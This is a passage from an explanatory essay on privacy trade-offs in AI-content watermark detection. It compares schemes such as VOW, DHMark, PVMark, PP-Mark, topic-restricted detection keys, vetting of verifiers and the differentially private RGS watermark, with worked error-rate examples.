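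A digital signature is long, so embedding one takes about 1,000 tokens of text, according to Luan and colleagues. At that length they detected 97.4% of marked texts, but replacing some words with synonyms broke the signature. The loss of quality was a bigger problem. A model that normally solved 81% of a set of school maths problems solved 1.4% with this watermark, and a printed sample of its prose is close to gibberish. Fairoze and colleagues prove that their method doesn't noticeably change the text if every run of tokens is unpredictable enough, and they report that their tests support their formal claims. Maths answers from a small model evidently aren't unpredictable enough. Luan and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system, but bias is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

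*DHMark* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is designed to hide a short number in the text instead of a whole signature. The provider signs the number, which is 32 bits long in the default version, and lists it in a public registry. Its software spreads the number over many small yes-or-no equations, and each token in the text acts as a vote on one of them. The verifier tallies the votes using public information and looks for a registered number that fits. Changing a few words affects only a few votes, whereas it could make a hidden signature invalid. In tests with 30 prompts per setting, the detector accepted at least 29 of 30 texts after each of eight kinds of editing or reuse, and it accepted no texts from three sets that it should have rejected. However, zero errors in 30 tries is compatible with a false-positive rate of nearly 10%, which would be too high to justify accusing anyone.

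DHMark's registry could also be used for tracking. If a provider registered one number for each account, anyone could link an account's longer texts because they would match the same entry. Registering one number for each model would avoid this. Fu and colleagues' design allows either, since it only requires that the provider has signed the number.

Another approach is to release a neural network that recognises the mark. Luan and colleagues tested one such detector, UPV. It took only 8 milliseconds per text but wrongly flagged 1,748 of a million unmarked texts, nearly 300 times as many as VOW did.

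According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025), a mark that anyone can detect but only authorised parties can embed is a long-standing goal. Such a mark gives verifiers the most privacy of any design, because the provider doesn't even learn that a check took place, including when the verifier is the nurse's employer.

### Proving that the detector ran correctly

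*PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) uses a zero-knowledge proof to let a court check the provider's watermark test. The provider first publishes a commitment to its watermark key. In a dispute, it runs its detector on the text and proves that it counted the green tokens correctly with the committed key. The court can verify the proof in under two seconds. Because the provider must use the committed key, it can't disown a harmful text by secretly testing it with a different one.

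PVMark keeps the provider's key secret from the court and the public, but it does not keep the text secret, because the text is a public input to the proof. The provider must see the text to make the proof, and anyone who checks the proof must see it too. This hardly matters for a text already in evidence, but the journalist would be no better off than with the upload portal.

PVMark has a version for SynthID-Text, which VOW lacks. For a text of 2,000 tokens, setting up and generating the proof took about 175 seconds, compared with 30 for a green-list watermark. That is fast enough for a lawsuit but far too slow for a platform that screens posts. The provider would also have to change how it watermarks text, because proofs involving commonly used hash functions take a great deal of computation.

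### PP-Mark

*PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to pictures. The verifier runs the detector on her own computer, so she doesn't have to share the picture. The proof hides the producer's marking key from everyone who checks the picture.

The type of image generator Ko and Kim tested starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. PP-Mark hides a pattern in that noise. To choose the pattern, the software hashes the prompt, the model's name, the picture's size and the random starting number, or seed. It then hashes the result together with the secret key to produce a value they call the binding, which they publish with the picture. The binding determines the pattern, but nobody can produce a valid binding without the key.

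The producer's software also creates a proof file, or receipt, showing that the binding came from a real key and that the software put the right pattern into the noise. Checking every position would be slow, so the proof covers 32 positions out of 1,000, and the producer can't choose which. This spot check would catch a problem 98.7% of the time if 125 positions were wrong, but only about 28% of the time if ten were wrong.

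A verifier can use PP-Mark in two ways. In score mode, her computer estimates the original noise from the picture and measures how well the pattern fits, which takes 0.72 seconds. This works on most altered copies, including 94% of heavily compressed ones, but somebody with full access to the detector could often fool the score. In accept mode, she also checks the receipt. This mode rejected every forgery in the published tests, but the receipt is valid only if every pixel is unchanged, so a screenshot can't pass.

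Ko and Kim acknowledge that an ordinary digital signature is a simpler way to show that a picture is unaltered, and that it works just as well if the verifier trusts the signer. A Content Credential already provides such a signature. PP-Mark adds evidence that the signer embedded the watermark, which would interest a regulator more than a journalist.

Each receipt is 2.81 megabytes and, by Ko and Kim's estimate, takes 17 seconds to issue. A provider that made a million pictures a day would need nearly 200 machines running around the clock. It could avoid most of that computation by issuing receipts only on request, which Ko and Kim regard as a suitable use. But then the verifier would have to request a particular picture's receipt, and the provider would again learn which picture interested her. PP-Mark gives the verifier full privacy only if the receipt already accompanies the picture or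 is available from somewhere the provider doesn't watch.

The person who made the picture has less protection. The published data includes the hash of the prompt, model, size and seed. Somebody who suspects what the prompt was can hash their guess with every possible seed and look for a match. If seeds are 32-bit numbers, that takes 4.3 billion attempts per guess, which a good graphics card can do in seconds. Adding a long random number to the hashed data would prevent this.

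Ko and Kim suggest including a key identifier in the metadata so that verifiers can tell when a key has expired or leaked. If each customer had a separate key, the identifier would also link that customer's pictures, just as a reused camera certificate links photos. Ko and Kim warn that stronger verification tools may make content more traceable where anonymity matters.

### Searching a database privately

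None of these methods helps a verifier compare a picture with a provider's stored fingerprints. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) proposes doing this with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The database operator can compare an encrypted fingerprint with its records without learning what the picture looks like. The proposed version involves several parties, so that no single one can decrypt everything. The search can find only registered pictures, and the paper calls it unreasonable to expect every image on the internet to be registered.

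### Whose privacy improves

| Method | What leaves the verifier's computer | Secret it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online detector | The content, the account and the time | The provider's key, from verifiers |
| Fairoze and colleagues; DHMark | Nothing | The provider's marking keys, from everyone; the text, from the provider |
| VOW | Blinded pairs, their number, the account and the time | The text, from the service; the key, from verifiers |
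| PVMark | The whole text | The provider's key, from the court and the public |
| PP-Mark | Nothing, if the verifier already has the receipt | The producer's key, from everyone who checks |

Protecting the verifier also protects the author if the verifier is on the author's side. When the journalist uses VOW, the provider doesn't receive the complaint and can't search its records for it, so the nurse is safer. For text, VOW looks like the most practical option in the table because it works on a few paragraphs and has a well-tested error rate.

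If the verifier is hostile, the same privacy works against the author. The hospital could run every anonymous complaint it receives through a public detector and treat a positive result as a reason to look for staff who use chatbots. An ordinary detection service would have a log of those checks, which a court or regulator might later use to find out what the hospital had done. With VOW, the provider would still notice if one account made 10,000 checks in a night, but it couldn't tell whether the texts were complaints or press releases, and with a public key it wouldn't know about the checks at all.

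VOW and public keys limit what the provider learns about a check, but not what the verifier learns about the content. VOW gives the verifier more information about the content than a yes-or-no answer would. A provider that wanted to let the hospital test press releases but not complaints couldn't enforce that rule by reading the hospital's queries, so it would have to build the rule into the detection key, as *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* proposes.

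## Limiting which content each verifier can test

If a detection key worked on the hospital's press releases but not on anonymous complaints, the hospital couldn't use it to look for the nurse. Limits like this might also help people who publish under their own names, since even a yes-or-no result reveals something about a known author.

### When the author is known

In May 2026, two days after the Commonwealth Short Story Prize announced its regional winners, a writer complained on Twitter that one of the stories seemed AI-generated. Another user ran it through a detector from the company Pangram, which flagged it as 100% AI-generated, according to Pangram's *AI Is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction*. Granta, the magazine that had published the story, asked Claude about it, and Claude concluded that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". The author insists the story is his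 own work, according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026).

Pangram's software looks for phrasing typical of AI, and Claude only gave an opinion, so neither check involved a watermark. A watermark test would have a better-understood error rate, but a positive result would still be open to dispute, because Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

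Masnick (2026) argues in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* that a watermark reduces every kind of AI use to a yes or no, which people hostile to AI can use as an accusation. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* imagines a scientist who isn't a native English speaker and asks Claude to put hard-won ideas into fluent English. The scientist's paper carries the same mark as a list of productivity tips that Claude wrote by itself.

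Laws generally don't require people to disclose every use of AI, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* points out, so a detector can expose AI use that the author was entitled to keep private. The Scholarly Kitchen's *We Can Now Track AI-Generated Content* (2026) observes that the decision to disclose is shifting away from authors. Some respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) were willing to disclose their AI use if they could explain how limited it was, but feared that a simple label would suggest they had done no work. Research described in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) found that students who felt guiltier about using AI were less willing to report it.

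Watermarking may do the most harm to the people with the best reasons to use AI. In August 2024, while OpenAI was still deciding whether to release a text watermark, it warned in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* that the mark could stigmatise AI as a writing tool for non-native English speakers. In *Silent Discrimination*, Xie analysed 1,500 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, at three levels of AI assistance, and concluded that current watermarks could disproportionately affect international students who use AI to improve their writing.

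Disabled students face a similar problem. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a review of research, describes students with ADHD, dyslexia, dyspraxia or autism who use ChatGPT when they struggle to concentrate or organise their thoughts. Students with visual and hearing impairments use it to summarise texts and structure assignments. A positive watermark test doesn't reveal a disability, since many other students also use AI, but a disabled student whose teacher asks for an explanation has to choose between disclosing a diagnosis and remaining under suspicion.

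A watermark may help disabled people who don't use AI. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) warns that false accusations can damage autistic people's education and job prospects. Software that relies on style may misclassify unusual human writing as AI-generated. A watermark test doesn't rely on style, so it should make fewer of these mistakes, though it would still expose students who did use AI for support.

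Verifiers also have legitimate reasons to check, for example when an exam is meant to show whether someone can write without help. Monash Lens quotes a commenter who thinks people object to watermarks only because they want to lie. That may be true of a student who cheats in such an exam, but the scientist broke no rule and has nothing to lie about.

### Scanning a person's posts

Checking many of a person's posts reveals more than checking one. Suppose a café owner posts under her own name about food, football and a dispute with the tax office. A stranger runs all her posts through a detector and finds the watermark in 18 of her 20 tax posts but none of the others. Her posts already showed that she had a tax problem, but the stranger can now infer that she probably needed help writing about it and so might believe a fake letter from an "adviser". Huang, Raffel and colleagues warn in *Attribute-based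 Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* that this kind of profiling could lead to targeted phishing, manipulation and attacks on a person's reputation.

The dates of marked posts can also be revealing. If every long post after a particular week carries the mark, and none did before, something may have changed in the author's life, such as an illness or a new subscription to an AI service.

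Short posts give less protection than they seem to, because the stranger knows that one person wrote them all and can test them together. Take twenty green-list posts of 40 tokens each, with half of the vocabulary green, and suppose 24 tokens in each post are green. Each post by itself scores

z = (24 − 20) / √10 ≈ 1.3

which is far below the threshold of 4. Pasted together, the posts contain 480 green tokens out of 800, and the score is

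z = (480 − 400) / √200 ≈ 5.7

which is well above it. A limit on the number of checks wouldn't prevent this, since the stranger needs only one check for each topic.

Some tools already label people's posts, although they rely on style instead of watermarks. Pangram's browser extension does this on Twitter, LinkedIn and Substack, and Axios reports that Substack has built Pangram's detection into its platform.

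### Tying the watermark to a topic

Huang and colleagues illustrate their solution with an academic conference that wants to find AI-written papers. If the conference published a detector, authors could keep editing an AI-written paper until it passed. The conference could give a secret key to its area chairs, the senior academics who each oversee one subject. But an ordinary key would let the robotics chair test medical papers too, so the conference needs keys that each work on only one subject.

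Their method combines two cryptographic tools. The first is a *constrained* pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function is the kind of keyed function that picks the lists in a green-list watermark, and the constrained version also lets the owner of the master key make restricted keys. A key restricted to medicine gives the same number as the master key for the input "medicine". For a forbidden input, its holder can't tell the correct number from a random one.

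The second tool is a pseudorandom code, a type of error-correcting code. Its codewords are strings of zeros and ones that look random to anyone without the key. Someone with the key can recognise a codeword even after a small share of its bits has changed.

Suppose an author asks a chatbot to write part of a paper about finding tumours in scans. The provider's software marks the text as follows:

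1. The model writes a draft, and a classifier, a program that sorts texts by topic, labels it "medicine".
2. The software feeds this label and the master key into the constrained function and gets a number.
3. It uses the number to create a key for a pseudorandom code, then produces a fresh codeword with that key.
4. The model writes the text again, with the codeword replacing some of its usual random choices. The author receives this second version.

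In the prototype, the software splits the possible next tokens into two groups with nearly equal total probability, one for 0 and one for 1. The next bit of the codeword then often determines which group the next token comes from. The software adjusts how often this happens so that, averaged over all codewords, each token is as likely as it would be without a watermark.

**A permitted check.** The medicine chair's software labels the paper "medicine" and feeds the label into her restricted key. This gives the same number as in step 2, so the software creates the same code key. It then works out which group each token came from to get a string of bits. The string is close to a codeword, so the result is positive.

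**A forbidden check.** The robotics chair's software also labels the paper "medicine", but his key doesn't give the right number for that label. Without the number, he can't create the code key, so the bits in the paper look random to him. He could override the label and enter "robotics", which his key works for, but this would create the key to the robotics code, and the paper contains a codeword from the medicine code. He would get a negative result, just as he would for a paper written without AI.

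A conference with 30 separate subjects could do much the same with 30 ordinary watermark keys. The constrained function becomes useful when topics can be combined. If a text can contain any combination of 50 topics, there are 2^50 possibilities, or more than a quadrillion. A provider couldn't store a key for each, but it could derive one restricted key that covers every combination containing medicine.

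### What the proofs cover

Huang and colleagues prove four properties of this design. Consistency means that, on a permitted topic, checking text with a restricted key gives the same result as checking it with the provider's master key. Undetectability means that someone whose key doesn't cover a topic can't distinguish marked text on that topic from the model's ordinary output. This would prevent a stranger with a key for football from telling that the café owner's tax posts are marked.

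The other two properties concern attacks on the watermark. Robustness means that an attacker whose key doesn't cover a text can't remove its mark by changing a small share of the tokens, even after studying many marked texts. Soundness means that an attacker with such a key, but without access to the marking system, can't write a text on a forbidden topic that tests as marked under the master key. All four properties can fail, but the probability of failure quickly becomes negligible as the keys get longer.

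The cryptographic assumptions are fairly standard. For example, the codes are secure if a large system of yes-or-no equations is hard to solve when some of the answers are wrong. But Huang and colleagues note that others have published attacks on some practical versions of these codes, so a provider would have to choose its version carefully.

The assumptions about language are harder to satisfy. The text must contain enough unpredictable choices to hold the codeword. The classifier must give the draft and the second version the same label almost every time, and small edits must not change the label. The robustness proof compares only texts of equal length, so it covers replacing a word but not adding or deleting one. In the prototype, additions and deletions destroy the mark very effectively.

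The proofs also assume that the attacker has only one restricted key, but a conference would issue dozens. If the medicine and robotics chairs shared their keys, they could test papers in both subjects, and the proofs don't rule out that the two keys together would also reveal something about papers in a third.

### How well the prototype worked

Huang and colleagues built their prototype with a small language model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, and five topics: medicine, economics, art, software and sports. They used one prompt per topic, such as a request to explain how stem cell therapy is used in medicine, and generated about 50 answers to each. Keys for the correct topic detected 86% to 98% of the answers.

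Keys for the wrong topics also gave positive results for 14% to 33% of the answers, about 23% on average. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the false-positive rate of the code they used, which often accepts unrelated strings of bits. If so, the wrong keys didn't reveal much about the forbidden texts, because they would have given about as many positive results for unmarked text.

Positive results from the correct keys aren't reliable either. Suppose the medicine chair tests 100 papers, ten of which are AI-written, and the detector wrongly flags 23% of the others. She would correctly flag about nine papers and wrongly flag about 21. Huang and colleagues say a better code would directly reduce the errors, so this is a weakness of the prototype and not necessarily of the idea.

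The prototype is also slow. It took 10.5 seconds to generate 400 marked tokens and 16.4 seconds to generate 600, compared with 5.6 and 5.8 seconds without a mark. The real slowdown is probably smaller, because the unmarked texts were generated in batches, which is more efficient. The cryptography takes almost no time, and issuing all the detection keys took less than a millisecond. Most of the time goes to running the language model, which has to make an extra calculation for every marked token.

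Detection took 4.6 seconds for 400 tokens because the verifier's software also has to run the language model to work out which group each token came from. Needing the model is a serious obstacle for a company like Anthropic, which doesn't let outsiders download Claude. Anthropic would have to run the checks on its own servers, so verifiers would again have to show it their texts. And if Anthropic ran every check itself, it could reject forbidden topics with an ordinary software rule, so the restricted keys would add little. They would be more useful with an open model, or with a way to read the codeword that doesn't require the model.

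### What a topic limit can't control

Even if the prototype worked perfectly, the medicine chair could still misuse her key on papers in her own subject, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. She could test a rival's paper out of spite, or keep testing her own AI-written paper until it passed. The method also wouldn't help the student with dyslexia, because a teacher with a key for history essays could still test every history essay in the class.

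Topics are also a poor substitute for the limits people want. Huang and colleagues give the example of a company's compliance team that should be able to check published reports but not confidential memos. The classifier works only from the text, so it might recognise a memo by its format, but it can't determine whether a report has been published. The hospital has the same problem if an anonymous complaint and a press release both discuss staffing on the same ward.

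If a text covers two topics, a verifier with the key for either one may be able to test it. When Huang and colleagues asked the model how software had changed the art world, they detected 98% of the answers with the art key and 98% with the software key. If the café owner compared her tax dispute to a bad refereeing decision, and the classifier labelled the post "tax" and "football", the stranger with the football key could test it after all.

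Wrong labels can cause both leaks and missed detections. If the classifier consistently labels a medical paper "software", the software chair can test it and the medicine chair can't. If it labels the draft "medicine" but the second version "software", the mark and the label don't match. Neither the chairs nor the provider will then find the mark by the normal procedure, although the medicine chair could find it by overriding the label. Huang and colleagues report that their classifier made a significant number of mistakes.

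The restrictions don't apply to the provider, whose master key works on every topic. The provider can also issue a key that covers all topics. Anyone who held such a key could scan the café owner's entire history, and she could not tell that the key existed. If a court or government ordered the provider to issue one, the cryptography would not prevent the provider from complying.

### Vetting the verifier

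Anthropic currently chooses who can use its text detector, which is in a private preview. Organisations apply through an online form. Those eligible include law enforcement, the media, EU civil society groups and some companies that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the law. Anthropic plans to widen access over time. Anyone can check a file for Claude's signed metadata with the tool described in Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, but that tool doesn't check text. According to PLMJ, the EU Code of Practice restricts watermark detection in free-form text to specialists.

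Google also vets people who want to use its full SynthID portal for images, audio and video. Google DeepMind's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* requires applicants to be working journalists or verification professionals with a corporate email address linked to a Google account. Applicants give their name, region and publisher, but are not asked what they intend to check. Google refers everyone else to more widely available tools, such as the SynthID check in the Gemini app.

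Anthropic's list also describes types of organisation, not types of text. Suppose an approved police force is investigating anonymous threats against a judge. A detective could test the threats and then test a statement his former wife had written for their custody case. If he found a watermark, he could suggest to the court that her account wasn't in her own words. The vetting would have confirmed only that he works for the police. Someone reviewing the detector's log might notice the second check, but only after he had seen the result.

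A key restricted to threatening letters would prevent the second check if the classifier labelled the statement correctly. But it would also let the detective test an angry letter to a landlord that the classifier mislabelled as a threat.

Vetting allows for rules that no topic classifier could enforce. Anthropic could require a case number for each check, limit how many checks a police force makes, and cut off a force that breaks the rules. A restricted key that a verifier could use on their own computer would be harder to take back. Anyone with a copy could use it until the provider changed the master key, and could still use it on older texts after that.

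A positive result can also help police begin to trace an anonymous author. If detectives find Claude's watermark in an anonymous letter, they know Anthropic may have a record of the conversation that produced it, and they can ask a court to order its disclosure. Without the detector, they might have to guess which company to ask. Neither vetting nor a topic limit would prevent this when the police have permission to test the letter.

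As long as Anthropic runs the checks on its own servers, careful vetting seems more practical than attribute-based watermarking, provided that somebody outside the police reviews how the police use the detector. The log of checks wouldn't have to store the texts. The detective's name, the case number and the topic label could be enough for a reviewer to ask why an investigation into threats against a judge had involved a custody statement.

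## Measuring AI use without identifying individual texts

An ordinary detector gives a result for each text, which is often also a judgment of the person whose name is on it, however carefully the provider chooses its verifiers. Some verifiers don't need results for individual texts. For example, a university that wants to know whether students use AI more in history than in law needs only an overall percentage for each subject.

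Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, designed a watermark to measure AI use without identifying individual texts. The mark is so faint that one text gives very little evidence of whether it came from the marked model, but a thousand texts together show roughly how many did. The idea comes from a method for asking people embarrassing questions.

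### Randomised response

Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 students whether they have ever cheated in an exam. Each student flips a coin in private. Those who get tails answer truthfully. Those who get heads flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. A student who cheated has a 75% chance of saying yes, and one who didn't has a 25% chance, so a yes doesn't prove that a student cheated.

The researcher can still work out how common cheating is, because the coins add a known amount of noise. If a share Y of the students says yes, the estimate is

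2 × (Y − 0.25)

so 400 yeses out of 1,000 mean that about 30% cheated.

*RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) uses this survey to introduce a system that Google tried in its Chrome browser to collect statistics about users' settings. It measures the students' protection with a ratio: a yes is three times as likely from a student who cheated as from one who didn't (0.75 / 0.25), and neither answer separates the two groups by more than that. Local differential privacy is the general name for such a limit, which is written as e^ε. Here ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and a smaller ε means more privacy. It is "local" because each student adds the noise before answering, and so doesn't have to trust the researcher to keep a secret.

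The noise makes the survey less precise. Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965), which introduced the method with a spinner instead of coins, gives an example in which half the population has the sensitive trait and the spinner produces a true statement 75% of the time. The survey then needs about 400 people for a standard error of five percentage points, while a direct survey would need about 100 if everyone told the truth.

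### A limit on what the key can reveal

A watermark can obey the same kind of limit. Let p(y) be the probability that the unmarked model writes the text y in response to a prompt, and q(y | k) the probability that the marked model writes it when the secret key is k. Han and Hashimoto call a watermark ε-locally differentially private if, for every text and every key,

e^(−ε) p(y) ≤ q(y | k) ≤ e^ε p(y)

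With ε = 1, marking can raise a text's probability to at most 2.72 times its original value and lower it to no less than 37% of that value. These bounds hold even for someone who has the key. Unlike with vetting or topic limits, the protection for a single text therefore doesn't depend on who gets the key.

A watermark can break this limit even if it doesn't change how likely each word is on average. A mark like Anthropic's, which changes only the source of the randomness, can leave "grey" and "overcast" exactly as likely as before when averaged over all possible keys. But a provider uses particular keys, and under any one of them some texts become much more likely than others. Han and Hashimoto point out that reliable detection depends on this difference, so it conflicts with privacy.

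The limit would also restrict account tracing. Han and Hashimoto show that one text can raise the probability of any key by a factor of at most e^(2ε). If each of a million accounts had its own key, then at ε = 1 a text could raise the probability that it came from a particular account from one in a million to at most about seven in a million.

The definition compares the marked model with the unmarked version of the same model, not with human writers. It therefore doesn't stop software from recognising AI phrasing or limit what a provider can find in its logs.

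### One colour per text

Han and Hashimoto's Red-Green Sequence (RGS) watermark adapts the green-list method by colouring the whole text red or green instead of colouring each token. The software feeds the text and a secret key into a hash function, which returns a very large number. The text is green if the number is below a threshold and red otherwise. With the threshold at the halfway point, about half of all possible texts are green, and so are about half of the texts that people write themselves.

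To mark a reply, the simplest version of RGS, the parallel sampler, has the model write several complete candidates. The software colours them all and then favours the green ones as much as the privacy limit allows. If a share P of the candidates is green, it returns a green one with probability

Q = min(e^ε P, 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − P))

The e^ε P part limits how much probability any green candidate can gain, and the other part limits how much any red candidate can lose.

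Suppose ε = 1 and ten of 20 candidates are green. The two parts come to 1.36 and 0.816, so the software returns a green text 81.6% of the time. The chance of returning each green candidate rises from 5% to about 8.2%, and the chance for each red candidate falls from 5% to about 1.8%. Each red candidate then has 37% of its original probability, the minimum allowed.

Suppose a teacher has the key and considers an essay equally likely to be marked or unmarked. A green result is 0.816 / 0.5, or 1.63, times as likely for a marked essay as for an unmarked one. This likelihood ratio raises the probability that the essay is marked from 50% to about 62%. A red result has a ratio of 0.37 and lowers the probability to about 27%, so neither result would justify an accusation.

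An ordinary green-list watermark gives the teacher much more evidence, because every token adds to it. In the earlier example, 130 of the text's 200 tokens were green. If marked writing averages 65% green, each green token multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.3 and each red one by 0.7, giving a ratio of about 9,300 for the whole text. Doubling the length at the same share of green tokens squares the ratio, to about 87 million.

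Making each token's mark fainter would be of limited help, because the evidence adds up across tokens. To guarantee that a 500-token text stays within ε = 1, the simplest approach allows each token only 0.002. Han and Hashimoto tried a more efficient way of dividing the allowance among tokens and found it somewhat promising, but they say the estimates aren't yet accurate enough.

*SimpleMark* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also limits how far the watermarked model may depart from the unmarked one when the key is known, but it applies the limit to each token separately. Over a whole text, the small departures carry enough information to recover a message, which Kim and colleagues say could be a user identifier. They also prove that nobody can recover even one bit if the key doesn't change the model's probabilities. Any working watermark must therefore reveal some information, and a privacy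 limit has to cover the whole text to protect its author.

### A cheaper way to choose

Han and Hashimoto's rejection sampler usually needs only one or two complete replies, which is much less wasteful than writing 20 and discarding 19. The model writes a candidate reply, and the software returns it if it is green. If it is red, the software returns it with probability e^(−ε), which is 37% at ε = 1, and otherwise discards it and has the model try again. After a set number of attempts (20 in the experiments), the software returns the last candidate whatever its colour.

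With half of all texts green, this takes an average of about

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37) ≈ 1.5

candidates per reply. The saving has a cost in accuracy, since the rejection sampler makes only about 73% of marked texts green, compared with 81.6% for the parallel sampler.

Even a 50% increase in writing would be expensive for a large provider, but the increase may not need to be that high. In the experiments, the colour depended only on the first 50 or 100 tokens. A service that did the same could discard a red candidate after its opening, so the extra work on a long reply would be small. The user would also wait less, because the service could start showing the reply once an opening was accepted.

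### From colours to a percentage

Suppose a university has 1,000 essays, 300 of which a student got from a model that uses the parallel sampler at ε = 1. About 245 of those will be green, along with about 350 of the 700 others, for a total of 595. The university doesn't know the 300, but it can recover it from the share of green essays:

estimated share marked = (share green − 0.5) / (0.816 − 0.5) = (0.595 − 0.5) / 0.316 ≈ 30%

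The total won't be exactly 595 every time. Its standard deviation is

√(300 × 0.816 × 0.184 + 700 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 14.8 essays

and each percentage point of AI use adds only about 3.2 green essays, so the estimate has a standard error of 14.8 / 3.2, or nearly five points. The university could report that the true figure is probably between 21% and 39%. With the rejection sampler, the standard error would be 6.6 points.

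This is accurate enough to tell whether AI use is rare or routine, but not to detect a rise from 30% to 33%. Quadrupling the number of essays halves the error. Rare use is especially hard to measure, because the error would still be about five points if only 2% of the essays were marked. The university would need roughly 100,000 essays to reduce it to half a point. Han and Hashimoto say low shares are the main difficulty for their estimator, and think the problem may be inherent in this kind of noise.

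### The experiments

Han and Hashimoto tested the rejection sampler with four fairly small language models, three from the Qwen3 family and one from Llama. In the main test, the models continued 500 snippets of web text from the C4 collection. In each trial, they mixed marked and unmarked continuations into a pool of 2,000, with a marked share from 10% to 90%, and estimated that share from the colours alone. For each share, they used 20 keys and 50 pools per key.

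At ε = 1, the mean squared error was 0.0019, or a typical error of about 4.4 percentage points. On average, the middle 90% of estimates fell within about 7.2 points of the centre, narrowing to 4.0 points at ε = 2 and 3.1 at ε = 3. The average bias, meaning the error that remains after averaging many estimates, was below 0.4 points in all three cases. These results are close to what an ideal randomised survey would give, so on varied text RGS adds almost no error beyond the deliberate noise.

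The essay test was harder. Each pool had only 100 essays, all answering the same prompt, as in a large class with one assignment. Even at ε = 2, a weaker privacy limit, the typical error was about 10.6 percentage points, although the bias was still only 0.4. A teacher with 30 AI-written essays out of 100 might therefore get an estimate of 20% or 40%.

Computer code gave worse results because it can be predictable, and the bias was visible when few of the answers were marked. If an exercise has only one sensible solution, that solution has a fixed colour under the key. If that colour is red, the software cannot favour green, because the answer will be red even if the model tries 20 times. When many students submit the same solution, they also get the same colour, so their colours don't average out.

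Han and Hashimoto found that longer openings, more varied prompts and more randomness in the model's word choices all reduced the error. The provider can also raise the share of texts that count as green, which makes the estimate noisier but reduces the bias that comes from predictable text. This is worthwhile for large pools, because averaging over many texts removes most of the noise but not the bias.

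Sampling took little compute at every setting. The models wrote an average of fewer than 1.5 candidates per reply at ε = 0.5 and 1, and about two at ε = 2 and 3.

The unmarked texts in these tests also came from language models. Human writing is probably more varied, which should help, but a test with real student essays would be more convincing.

### Many texts by one author

This privacy limit isn't enough for the café owner from the previous section, because it covers one text and she has posted many. O'Reilly's *Eyes on the Privacy Unit* warns that the unit a privacy guarantee protects may not correspond to a person, which makes the guarantee hard to interpret.

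Suppose someone with the key checks ten texts by one author, all written with the parallel sampler at ε = 1 or all unmarked, and every one is green. If the colours are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply:

1.63¹⁰ ≈ 134

This turns even odds into a probability above 99%. But even if all ten texts were marked, all ten would be green only about 13% of the time. Eight out of ten is more typical and gives a ratio of only about 7. More texts typically give stronger evidence. If AI wrote all of the café owner's 20 tax posts, about 16 would be green, for a ratio of about 46. An author with 100 marked texts would typically have about 82 green ones, for a ratio of around four billion.

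Surveys have the same weakness. Erlingsson and colleagues calculate that if one person answers the coin-flip question 100 times and says yes 75 times, the chance that the true answer is no is about 1 in 10²⁴. They propose flipping the coins once, saving the noisy answer and basing every later answer on it. Repeating the question then reveals the saved answer, but the person can still say that the coins determined it.

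Han and Hashimoto acknowledge that RGS doesn't guarantee privacy over unlimited queries by a single user, and they explain why reusing a saved noisy answer, as a survey can, wouldn't fix this. In a survey, people without the sensitive trait also save a noisy answer, so a long run of yeses could come from either group. But a watermark can't change text that people write themselves. If the provider decided once to make all of the café owner's AI posts green, 20 out of 20 would be green. Someone who wrote without AI would get that result about once in a million tries, so the saved answer would expose the café owner faster than fresh noise does. Making all her posts red would be just as conspicuous.

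The provider could keep several texts together within the limit by using a smaller ε for each, such as 0.1 per text to keep ten texts within a total of 1. But the marked texts would then be only about 55% green, and the university would need about 50,000 essays to match the accuracy it had with 1,000.

The provider could instead keep the key and report only percentages for large groups. It would need to watch for people who ask about 1,000 posts and then about the same posts without the café owner's 20, because comparing exact answers would reveal how many of hers were green. Verifiers would also have to show the provider their texts again.

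RGS therefore protects a student whose work the teacher will test once, but it gives little protection to a columnist, a blogger, or an employee whose emails are all on the company's server.

### What editing does to the estimate

Changing one token in the part of the text that determines its colour gives the text a new colour, which is green half the time, so an edited text looks the same as an unmarked one. If 300 of the university's 1,000 essays came from AI and students fixed a typo in the opening of 150 of those, the estimate would fall from 30% to about 15%. An ordinary green-list watermark would easily survive those corrections.

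Sensitivity to edits is probably the biggest obstacle to using RGS, because people edit AI text for many innocent reasons. Han and Hashimoto suggest error-correcting codes or hash functions that give similar texts the same hash, but they leave both for future work. For now, an RGS estimate is best understood as the share of texts that people took from the model and did not edit.

They also hope that privacy will make users less likely to remove the mark. Users who dislike being tracked have a reason to paraphrase their text until the mark disappears, but they have much less reason to do so if the mark can't expose individual texts. It is unclear whether users would respond this way, and survey evidence is mixed.

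For *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) recruited 6,505 people online to play dice games in which they could cheat to win two dollars, and then asked whether they had cheated. The researchers could observe or estimate the actual cheating and compare it with the answers. Two versions of randomised response did no better than a direct question at reducing misreporting. Another version led to fewer false denials but also to more people confessing to cheating they hadn't done. However, Höglinger and Jann cite an older review in which randomised response gave more valid answers on average, although the results varied a lot.

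RGS avoids part of the problem, because software does the randomising and nobody has to understand the instructions. But users would still have to believe a provider's promise that the mark is faint, and many didn't believe Anthropic's promises about its watermark.

### Estimates without a watermark

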